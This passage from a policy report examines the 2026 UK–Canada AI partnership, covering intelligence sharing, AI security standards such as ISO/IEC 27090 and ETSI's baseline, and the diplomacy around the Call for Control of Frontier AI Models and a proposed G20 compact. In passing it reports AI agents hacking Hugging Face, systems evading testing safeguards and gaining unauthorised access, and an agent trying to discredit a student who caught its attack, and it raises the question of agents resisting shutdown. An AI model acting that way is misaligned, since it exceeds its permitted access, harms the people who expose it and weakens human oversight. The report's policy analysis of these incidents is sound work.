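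Canada could now tell the UK which services people missed most during the episode, how long patching took, and whether departments knew where they were using PHP. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also has a Frontier AI Lab that studies how AI can help defenders. The centre's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence* is the first in a planned series of articles about the lab's work.

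The UK could describe how its reporting rules work for the organisations that must follow them. This would be relevant in Ottawa, where the Conservative MP Raquel Dancho complained in April that Canada still lacked up-to-date laws for the risks from models like Mythos (Osman (2026), in *Canada is vulnerable to Anthropic’s Mythos, says Conservative industry critic*). A reporting law can help the government understand attacks better, but it also takes time from people who are trying to stop one. British experience could help Canada decide how much information to ask for in the first 24 hours.

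Most of these lessons could be public. A small town in Manitoba or Wales won't receive a Five Eyes report, but it could use a two-page guide on running its services without a website.

### Who can check what the governments share?

Keeping information inside government also keeps it from people who might notice what officials have missed. Transluce, a lab outside government, made the Library and Archives Canada case public without needing a security clearance. Reuters (2026) reported that a student outside the UK institute, who also needed no clearance, discovered an attempted attack that came from the institute's July test, and that the AI agent responded by trying to discredit him in public.

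Companies restrict outside checks too. After its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. But METR had access to the full data for only two days, according to BetaKit, although the incident involved 1,200 agents. If governments receive such data under similar conditions, they may have to rely on a company's own account of what happened.

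Some parliamentarians can see secret material. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. Its remit centres on the intelligence agencies and may not cover the AI institute. The MPs who questioned the institute's director in October sit on an ordinary committee, which does not routinely see secret material.

Canada's arrangements are broader on paper. A committee of security-cleared parliamentarians and a separate expert review agency can both examine national security work in any federal department, which could include the Canadian institute's. But originator control would probably require either body to get British consent before publishing material from the UK. Members of the public would find it even harder to obtain such material, because British freedom of information law exempts material from GCHQ and Canadian law generally protects information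 that foreign governments supply in confidence.

Once a year, the two governments could publish how many AI warnings they had exchanged, how long each country typically took to tell the other about a discovery, and how many of the warnings they had later made public. A hostile state would learn little from the previous year's totals, but Parliament could see whether the promise to "enhance" information-sharing was having any effect.

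They could also give each secret a review date. Security researchers often allow a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which protects users at first and then puts pressure on the company. A fixed deadline for publishing a finding about biological weapons would be reckless, but officials could review the finding after 90 days and would have to give a reason for keeping it secret.

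## Agreeing on AI security standards

In October 2026 the two governments said they would develop interoperable standards together, going beyond their 2024 promise to exchange information about standards. This work has to be more open than the intelligence sharing because companies cannot follow a standard they have not seen. The two countries already give companies much the same advice on securing AI, but they differ in how firmly they word it and in whether anyone can certify that a company has followed it.

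### Standards, laws, codes and certificates

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as cutting a screw thread or protecting an AI model. A committee of specialists, usually from companies, governments and universities, writes it. Companies can choose whether to follow a standard, unless a law or contract requires it.

Two international organisations, ISO and IEC, publish many computing standards together. Their members are national bodies, including the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Standards Council of Canada. Europe also has regional organisations, including ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications and digital technology.

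A law differs from a standard because a parliament passes it and courts enforce it. A code of practice is usually voluntary, like most standards, but a government can write one without a committee's agreement. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a company, product or service meets rules that someone else wrote.

Specialists call this kind of checking conformity assessment. The Standards Council of Canada's *Using Conformity Assessment to Test AI* distinguishes it from accreditation, which is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to do particular tasks, such as certifying companies. The Standards Council accredits certifiers in Canada, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does so in Britain.

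### Protecting a model or testing it for danger

"AI security standards" can mean standards that tell companies how to protect an AI system from attackers, or standards that would tell testers how to find out whether a model is dangerous. A developer could fully protect a model from theft and still sell it to customers whom it helps to make a pathogen.

Most of the documents that the two countries use are about protecting AI systems. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on ISO27001security, a website about information security standards, the newest ISO/IEC standard covers attacks that worry the owner of an AI system but leaves out hackers who use AI against other people. The British code of practice tells developers to test models before release, but as part of a security assessment.

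Standards for testing dangerous abilities are less developed. The international network of AI institutes has published advice on evaluations, which is not a standard. Canada and Germany agreed in February 2026 to establish "shared AI evaluation standards and benchmarks", according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Canadian innovation department (ISED) published in June. The department also promised $50 million to expand the Canadian institute, partly so that it could evaluate models. Part of the Treasury's new money for the UK institute is meant for technical standards.

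In the text the Cabinet Office published, the governments did not say which kind of standard they meant. They listed evaluation methods separately, under technical cooperation, so they probably meant mainly standards for protection.

### The British code and the European standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow it. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan.

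DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the code to ETSI's committee on securing AI to be turned into an international standard, and would later update the code to match the result. ETSI published a first version in April 2025, with 72 items under the 13 principles, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported.

A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December after national standards organisations voted for it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. The current version is 2.1.1. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave the national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline was 13 days before Britain and Canada renewed their partnership.

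ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess AI systems against the standard. Most codes of practice don't give assessors a method.

### Canada's guidance and its first certifier

Canada's closest counterpart to the British code is a list of advice, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*. The list covers more ground than the code, including deepfake fraud and staff use of unapproved AI tools. It is less exact, because the actions are short instructions to organisations of any size and the centre does not separate requirements from recommendations.

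The Standards Council of Canada consulted 220 Canadians for a 2021 roadmap on data governance and set up a standards programme for AI and data in 2022, according to its *Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Standardization Strategies and Tools* (2025). In autumn 2025 it invited bids for year-long projects on new areas of AI standards.

Its most practical result so far is in certification. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the council accredited MHM Advisory to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. The council had first run a pilot in which assessors examined both an organisation's management of AI and individual AI products. It planned to share the results with UKAS and other foreign accreditation bodies, according to the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit.

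In June 2026 the Canadian government promised to renew the council's funding for AI and to create a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" for products. It was still developing the scheme when ISED published *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a consultation that ran until 23 September. The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) advised clients that the consultation could lead to legislation, regulation or mandatory standards.

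It is also unclear what the new certificate will cover. In *Building Trust through Governance*, Coutinho and Potts (2026) criticised the Canadian strategy for lacking detail on how the government would carry it out. They want the certificate to include an assessment of a product's ethical effects. If the government agreed, a British company with good evidence of its security would still need that assessment to get the certificate.

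### The international standards

British and Canadian companies can both use ISO and IEC standards. Mondaq's *Standards for Artificial Intelligence Products* lists two of the main ones, a vocabulary of AI terms from 2022 and the management standard from 2023. Separate rules for certifiers followed in 2025.

The standard most relevant to AI security is ISO/IEC 27090. It came out on 14 October 2026, the day after the British and Canadian announcement, according to *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) lists it as a British Standard too.

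| Standard | Current edition | Subject | Use in certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | AI terms and concepts | None, it is a reference work |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI | Certifiers audit organisations against it |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | Competence of those certifiers | Accreditation bodies apply it to certifiers |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | 2026 | Attacks on AI systems and how to detect and limit them | None, it is guidance |

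The two national standards bodies already work together on this. In February they extended their cooperation agreement to 2028. Under it, they will collaborate at ISO and IEC and share forecasts about AI, according to BSI's *Canada–UK standards bodies extend cooperation to 2028* (2026). The agreement is based on the technical barriers chapter of the two countries' trade agreement. The governments didn't mention either body in October, so it is unclear whether they plan to add to this work or were partly describing it.

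### One requirement in two documents

Both countries want organisations to record where their training data came from. The main reason is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading or malicious material where a developer is likely to collect it. Developers often discover the attack only after training, if at all. With a good record, they can check whether they used the poisoned source.

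The British code requires developers to keep a record of where their public training data came from, how they collected it and what the model uses it for. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI kept this wording. The Cyber Centre's advice is to "Track data provenance" and "Curate versioned datasets". It also recommends an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components of an AI system.

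| | British code | Cyber Centre's list |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Developers | Organisations in general |
| Force | A requirement of a voluntary code | Advice |
| Data covered | Data from public sources | No limit given |
| Minimum record | Source, date and time, as a recommendation | None given |
| Further steps | Explain how the model uses the data | Keep versions of datasets, check new data for anomalies, prepare to undo bad updates |

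Suppose a firm in Leeds has trained an AI system on 40,000 public web pages and sells it to hospitals to summarise medical guidelines. A British hospital asks the firm to follow the code. The firm gives the hospital a log of each page's address and collection time, with a note on how the model uses the pages.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* is meant to inform what customers require of AI vendors. A hospital in Halifax, Nova Scotia, has put the Cyber Centre's advice into its contract with the firm. The log meets part of the contract, but the firm must also compile the bill of materials and show that it checks new data for anomalies. It must save each version of its dataset too, because web pages change and an address does not show what a page said when the firm collected it.

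That extra work may make the system safer. The waste comes from describing the same log in two formats, answering two questionnaires about it and perhaps paying two assessors to inspect it. Interoperable standards could remove much of this duplication, but the extra Canadian work would remain unless Canada dropped those steps or Britain accepted them too.

The British wording on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is much vaguer. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place if the weights could be confidential, so one assessor might accept restricted access while another might expect encryption.

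British and Canadian agencies already issued more exact advice with American, Australian and New Zealand partners in 2024, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint advisory on deploying AI systems securely* lists the agencies involved. *CISA releases guidance on deploying AI systems securely*, a summary by the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins, explains that organisations should encrypt stored weights and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect them. Officials could start by using that sentence in both countries' documents.

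The UK and Canada have no shared starting point for securing training data. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the US, Australia and New Zealand recommended a cryptographically signed database of data sources, which would make later tampering easier to detect. This is a stronger record than the British government's own code requires. Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025) does not name Canada among the countries involved.

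### From similar wording to recognition

Officials would begin by comparing the two countries' requirements line by line. For training data, they would note that both countries require a record of sources, and that only Canada also requires the datasets to be saved. This is mostly desk work, but it becomes harder where one country asks for "proportionate" measures and the other lists specific ones.

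They would then have to agree on how to test each requirement. If the Leeds firm has no record for 2% of its web pages, an assessor who checks 50 pages at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one gap, and an assessor who checks 200 has about a 98% chance. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about the same log if they had not agreed how many pages to check and how many gaps to allow.

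The Standards Council found this problem in its pilot. Sartoretto explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general. In riskier settings, certifiers also need a sector-specific scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety programmes already have.

Customers also need to trust the assessors. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited certifiers, whose competence and impartiality nobody has independently checked. His company benefits if customers follow that advice, but the warning is reasonable because a British hospital, for example, can't easily judge an unknown certifier in Ontario.

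Finally, each country has to accept the other's results. Accreditation bodies have a worldwide arrangement for this, which replaced two older ones. A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has run it since 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). UKAS takes part in the committees behind the arrangement. A Canadian certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore already be recognised in Britain, although customers and regulators decide whether it is enough. The arrangement doesn't extend to the Cyber Centre's ten actions, because the centre wrote them as advice and gave certifiers no criteria.

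The two countries could keep different rules. The *NB Assessment Checklist* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, is for reviewing organisations that assess radio equipment against European cyber security law. It is part of a programme on mutual recognition in telecommunications. NIST helps to establish who is fit to check equipment against the European requirements, which stay as they are. Britain and Canada could similarly let one assessor check the Leeds firm against both countries' requirements in a single visit.

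| Step | What already exists | In the October announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Map and align requirements | The British code, ETSI's standard, the Cyber Centre's advice and the ISO/IEC standards | Covered by the work on "interoperable standards" |
| Agree on test methods | ETSI's companion document and lessons from Canada's pilot | Evaluation methods for models only |
| Accredit assessors | At least one Canadian certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 | Not mentioned |
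| Accept each other's results | A worldwide arrangement between accreditation bodies | "Recognition" is an aim, with no procedure |

Even the aim is loosely worded, because recognising a security practice could mean accepting a foreign certificate or simply agreeing that the practice is good. The Leeds firm would save money only if its certificate were accepted.

### Slow committees and bigger markets

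The ISO/IEC committee started work on 27090 in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took four years to publish it. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post written shortly before the standard was published, cited it as an example of ISO's slow procedures and attributed the slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. That effort also makes companies in many countries more willing to use the standard.

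Keeping a standard general can help it last, but general requirements are hard to test. For example, a rule that developers must protect their models from theft will still make sense in ten years. A limit on how many questions a user may send to a model each hour is easier to check, but it could be out of date within months.

Governments can publish advice faster than standards bodies can agree on a standard. The British and Canadian cyber agencies and their Five Eyes partners have advised organisations on AI agents in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. The agencies can revise this advice without a vote of national standards bodies. However, a supplier cannot show customers a certificate that it has followed the advice.

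Following a standard may also improve security less than customers expect. Mishcon de Reya's *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* warns that organisations have fully met standards and still had poor security, and that a fixation on compliance can make security worse when the two share a budget. This is a good reason not to add unnecessary standards. It also supports mutual recognition, because a firm that answers one questionnaire instead of two has more time to fix its systems.

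A company that sells in the EU must obey EU law, whatever Britain and Canada agree. ETSI's standard makes this a little easier by explaining how its categories of company relate to those in the EU's AI Act, but a company that follows the standard may still not comply with the Act. For some products, ETSI is also writing "harmonised" standards, which companies can use to show that they comply with a particular EU law. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026) is a draft of one such standard. A company that sells voice assistants in Britain, Canada and France would probably design them around that standard first and consider a British–Canadian one later.

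American customers may have their own requirements, such as that suppliers use NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Most leading Western developers are American, and the UK and Canada, as mid-sized markets, can't offer them much in return for following another set of rules. *Canada’s National AI Strategy*, a commentary by the accountancy body CPA Ontario, says Canada's government accepts that it cannot govern AI in isolation. A joint standard is therefore more likely to succeed if it stays close to documents that companies already use.

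### Writing the first draft

Britain has already shown that a mid-sized country can influence an international standard by writing a draft early. ETSI turned the British code into a European standard in less than eleven months and changed little. The standard's definition of an end-user still mentions what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, a phrase left over from the British text. The standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK.

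ISO would be harder to persuade, since its members include the United States and China as well as European countries. Each national body has one vote, though, so Britain and Canada together have two and the United States has one. Two votes aren't enough to pass a standard, but they can help get a proposal onto the agenda, and other members may prefer to amend a good draft rather than start from nothing. Britain could also look for supporters during its G20 presidency in 2027.

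Britain has detailed requirements that European standards bodies have accepted, and Canada has piloted the certification of AI management. Together they could build on the companion document to ETSI's standard by writing testable criteria and sampling rules for the standard's most important parts. These would be more useful to suppliers than another list of principles. Officials could try this on a single requirement, such as the record of training data, before attempting all 72.

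The UK and Canada are too late to influence the first edition of ISO/IEC 27090. They have more room to shape standards for testing AI models for dangerous abilities, where the UK institute has years of experience and few countries have settled on a method. Canada has already promised to develop evaluation standards with Germany, so the three governments would need to coordinate. Otherwise, Canadian officials could be negotiating two different standards for the same test.

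## How the partnership fits each government's AI diplomacy

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership during an unusually busy autumn for AI diplomacy. Both governments described the dangers of frontier AI in similar terms and wanted countries to agree on how to manage them. But Canada signed two international appeals between September and November, and Britain was not among the first signatories of either.

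### The weeks before the announcement

Andy Burnham and Mark Carney met in northern England on 16 September, eight weeks after Burnham became prime minister. It was their first bilateral meeting, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UK and Canada discuss AI risks and defence ties* (2026). They discussed AI and stressed that governments and technology companies needed to tackle shared concerns, according to BriefTea's *Britain and Canada agree to work together on AI and online safety*, which summarises a Reuters story. They also discussed defence, since Canada has asked to join the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led military coalition of northern European countries.

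Carney had a more ambitious idea, a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, which he had discussed with other leaders, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Little is public about how it would work, but the name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of large economies, created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national regulators. The board agrees on recommendations, which its members apply at home, but it can't fine banks or pass laws.

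If Carney has something similar in mind, a technology stability board could agree on tests for frontier models and leave each government to enforce them. That would be easier to set up than a body with its own inspectors. But the Financial Stability Board had regulators to coordinate, and neither Britain nor Canada has a regulator for frontier AI.

On 18 September Solomon convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" on AI safety. The Cabinet Office text mentions the meeting only briefly and does not name the ministers or record a decision. Solomon was probably describing this meeting five days later, when he told reporters he had seen his counterparts after Carney raised the board with other leaders. He told the reporters Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for regulation but did not claim that it was leading the effort, so the October announcement gave him more credit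 than he had claimed.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland launched their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they made three requests.

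They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The wording does not specify whether laws or the companies' own rules would make the testing mandatory.

They asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. This access matters to signatories such as Moldova and Kenya. A small country without its own testers has to rely on what a developer or a larger government tells it about a model.

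Third, the signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments choose in advance as a trigger for action.

Suppose governments had agreed that the institution would call a meeting once a model could break into a hardened company network without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in the UK institute's November tests, although a setup error gave it a head start. The institution would first have to decide whether the head start mattered, and perhaps have someone repeat the test. It would need a method that every member accepted and a developer willing to provide the model. British and Canadian testers would face the same problems in a coordinated evaluation, but with far fewer governments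 involved.

Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed at the launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 a day later. Carney signed for Canada. The original list also included Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

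Only some members of the groups to which Britain and Canada belong signed at the launch. Australia and Canada were the only Five Eyes countries to do so. Five of the ten members of the international testing network also signed, if von der Leyen's signature counts for the EU. Britain, which coordinates that network, was not among them.

### The American rejection

Donald Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He objected to international control, so his position did not rule out agreements with individual governments, and Burnham announced one a few hours later.

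In his first speech to the assembly, Burnham said Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. He gave no further detail, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) identified the two organisations involved as the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They will work on "trusted and interoperable capabilities" for places such as sea lanes and airspace. For example, a British system that spotted a hostile drone near a port might be able to warn an American ship directly.

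In the American partnership, defence organisations will develop and use AI systems, while in the partnership with Canada, the British and Canadian institutes study what can go wrong with them. The work overlaps on infrastructure, because a model that can attack a power grid concerns both groups. It is unclear whether the UK institute will take part in the American partnership.

Britain has long tried to work with other countries on AI without appearing to move away from Washington. In April, speaking about "middle powers", countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China, Liz Kendall promised to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada. She added that this would not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, Reuters reported. The five American companies with the largest data centres control about 70% of the world's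 AI computing power, which helps explain her caution.

By July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) was arguing that a strategy based on closeness to the United States alone "looks less sensible with every passing day". The US Embassy had warned that new British rules would burden American firms, and middle powers were finding that their access to American technology might be less stable than they had assumed.

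Middle powers have few alternatives ready, however. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* uses the example of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. It has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and the EU joined in June after initial opposition from France. Brookings argues that middle powers still default to frameworks convened in Washington when they have not built their own. A partnership between two institutes, which does not depend on an American invitation, is a very small start on such a framework.

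### Britain as an "honest broker"

The UK had not signed the Call by 22 September, when *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that the government was under pressure to do so. It is unclear whether it has signed since. It probably had not by 13 October, because the renewal text records Carney's signature and would probably have mentioned a British one too, but it gives Burnham's plans for the G20 as the British contribution.

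Burnham did not dismiss the Call, telling the UN that his own plan could include others' initiatives, such as Norway's proposal that week, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" that could bring a divided world together. To show it could, he cited its alliance with the United States, its ties to the EU, its cooperation with China, India and Brazil, and its seat on the Security Council.

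This suggests a tactical reason for not signing. Burnham would have to negotiate with Trump, and he may have thought this would be easier if he had not endorsed the international institution that Trump had just rejected. Signing was also difficult at home because the government had not decided whether to make testing compulsory. Neither reason means he disagreed with the Call's diagnosis.

The critics also had good arguments. The Call is not binding, and it asks UN members only to "explore" an institution. Australia and Canada also depend on American intelligence and American models, yet their prime ministers signed, as did leaders from seven of the nine other countries in the Joint Expeditionary Force. A British signature would have been especially significant because the UK institute already does much of what the Call asks of independent evaluators.

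Staying outside the Call did not make Britain neutral either. Burnham offered to broker an agreement between the great powers in the same speech in which he announced a defence partnership with the United States. Chinese officials may reasonably doubt that a country building military AI with the Pentagon will treat both sides alike, though they might still prefer a British draft to an American one.

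### The plan for the G20

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham wanted to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. At the UN, he sought one set of principles and standards. He promised a "new global code" at the Labour Party conference, as Breese reported. He also insisted that elected governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman (2026) in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

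The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Only five of those countries signed the Call at its launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. The United States, China, India and Brazil did not. If the aim is an agreement that covers the main developers of AI, the G20 is a better place to seek it than the Call's signatories, who already agree.

However, the G20 works by consensus. The country that chairs it sets much of the agenda and writes the drafts, but can't outvote anyone. Other members could easily weaken a requirement for independent testing before release into a sentence welcoming companies' voluntary efforts. Burnham therefore needs a proposal that Washington and Beijing will accept and that still changes how companies behave.

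The UK institute is to provide some of the technical material. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said the institute would take "a significant role" in shaping a common understanding of technical standards. He promised that the government would publish an initial list of areas for progress that afternoon. The next day Britain and Canada announced that they would jointly identify priority areas for international standards. The British list gave them an obvious starting point, but it also meant that Britain had begun to set the terms of the discussion before Canada joined.

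Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, when he warned that self-improving AI, systems that help build better versions of themselves, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the compact's main subjects as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

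All three have close equivalents in the Call, whose signatories wanted AI to remain under human control, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and independent evaluators to examine models. The Call's international institution is not on the list. If the compact follows that list, Burnham will have kept most of the Norwegian and Finnish proposal but dropped the part most likely to provoke Trump. Countries that signed the Call might accept this as a first step, or object that without an institution nobody would check that members comply.

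Chatham House has encouraged Britain to take the lead. In October, its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that the UK should help. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but that it needed the United States and China on board.

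That condition is demanding and seems hard to avoid. The other 17 countries in the G20 could agree on strict rules without affecting most frontier developers. The United States and China also have reason to distrust each other. An American president who limits a domestic company will want to know that Chinese companies face the same limit, and China's leaders will want the same assurance about American ones. Neither is likely to rely on the other's word, so an agreement on guardrails would need some way to check compliance.

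Britain and Canada can't bring the United States or China into negotiations, but their testers could help show that a proposed check works. For example, a rule that companies must be able to shut down a misbehaving agent is only useful if testers can tell whether the shutdown works when the agent tries to avoid it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Canada joined a second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed. All of these countries except France had been in the larger group of first signatories to the September Call.

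The main difference was that companies signed too. Ten did, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and Canada's Cohere, according to Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They committed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and develop and follow common technical standards.

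Having the companies sign the document is an advance on only making requests of them. But Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and Scott noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The promise of "some" independent testing is also so loose that a company could give one evaluator a week with a finished model and argue that it had complied.

Canada may have more to gain from the declaration than most signatories. Its institute has no publicly known arrangement for testing frontier models before release, and it can now cite a commitment that Anthropic and OpenAI made alongside Canada's prime minister. The companies did not specifically promise to let the Canadian institute test their models, so it would still have to negotiate. It would probably do better asking jointly with the UK institute, which both companies already know.

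Britain was not among the six countries that signed. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, so Britain's current position is unclear. It had less need of the testing commitment because the UK institute already works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But those arrangements do not give other countries the information that the signatories promised to disclose.

Three days after the Paris announcement, Narayan signed a bilateral statement on AI with Norway, one of the countries behind both Calls. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments said they would look for ways "UK and Norwegian initiatives" could reinforce cooperation in international forums, but they did not mention either Call. The wording allowed both governments to keep their own projects. It also suggests that Norway did not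 treat Britain's absence from the September list as a serious dispute.

### Canada's other partners

Canada has been building closer ties with Europe. Carney argued at Davos in January that middle powers should form coalitions issue by issue, with partners who agree on enough to act together. Germany has become one of Canada's most important partners on AI.

Solomon finished a visit to Berlin on 3 November, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). He and the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, discussed how to build on their countries' Sovereign Technology Alliance. Both governments had recently announced investments in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, and support for Cohere after its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The ministers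 also stressed the importance of common AI standards.

Wildberger called the approach "sovereignty through partnership", by which he meant pooling research and business strengths to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The approach goes well beyond the renewed partnership with Britain, which includes no plan to build or finance anything. The two efforts could support each other if LawZero's research produced a method that British and Canadian testers could use.

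RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada have often failed to turn their advantages in AI into practical use, and that their size holds them back. It proposes that they combine expertise, resources and standards so that they do not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The October announcement covers expertise and standards but not resources.

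### The agreements compared

Britain's oldest agreement of this kind is a memorandum concluded with the United States on 1 April 2024, seven weeks before Britain and Canada announced their first partnership. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum. Britain and the United States both intended to develop similar arrangements with other countries, so the Canadian partnership followed an existing plan.

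The memorandum with Australia dates from May 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information, conduct joint research and support the international testing network.

| | UK–Canada, October 2026 | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Norway, November 2026 | Canada–Germany, 2026 |
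|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Announcement, with no signed text published | Memorandum, with an official summary | Memorandum, with an official overview | Signed statement, published in full | Technology alliance and separate announcements |
| Testing | Regular exchanges on methods; "exploring" coordinated evaluations | Shared approach; at least one joint test | Share best practice; joint research on how to test | Share best practice; explore other practical work | Shared evaluation standards and benchmarks |
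| Information | Enhanced sharing, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Sharing across all the institutes' work, within laws and contracts | Emerging capabilities and risks | Capabilities and risks, with cyber agencies involved | No specific arrangement announced in November |
| Standards | Develop interoperable standards; choose international priorities | Work with other governments on standards for safety testing | Not in the overview | Look for opportunities in international standards | Promote common AI standards |
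| Money | No sum named | No sum in the summary | No sum in the overview | No sum named; depends on available resources | Investment in LawZero and support for Cohere |
| Follow-up | Regular expert exchanges, with no review date | Continue to look for new work | None in the overview | Regular ministerial contact; one department on each side coordinates | Ministers to build on the alliance |

The firmest and oldest promise about testing dates from 2024, when Britain and the United States said they intended to carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. Outsiders could check whether this happened, and the international network's first pilot that November may have fulfilled the promise. The British agreements of 2026 contain no equivalent target, even though testers have gained two years of experience. Officials may now see the network as the proper place for joint tests,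 or they may have become more careful about making promises that others can check.

It is unclear how much of the 2024 memorandum still operates. The British government referred in October to the UK institute's work with the US government on testing new models, so some cooperation seems to continue despite Trump's objection to global control.

The agreement with Norway is the easiest to follow up. It has a published text with two signatures, states that it creates no legal obligations and names the departments that will coordinate the work. A member of either parliament can therefore ask a particular minister what happened. It is less clear who is responsible for the partnership with Canada, especially while Burnham's reorganisation of government is unfinished.

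The Canadian partnership is the only one of the four British agreements whose published terms mention Five Eyes channels, although Australia and the United States are also members. It also has the clearest commitment to interoperable standards. If British and Canadian officials can produce a set of requirements that assessors in both countries accept, they will be able to show it to the other governments.

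### Do bilateral deals help or replace a global agreement?

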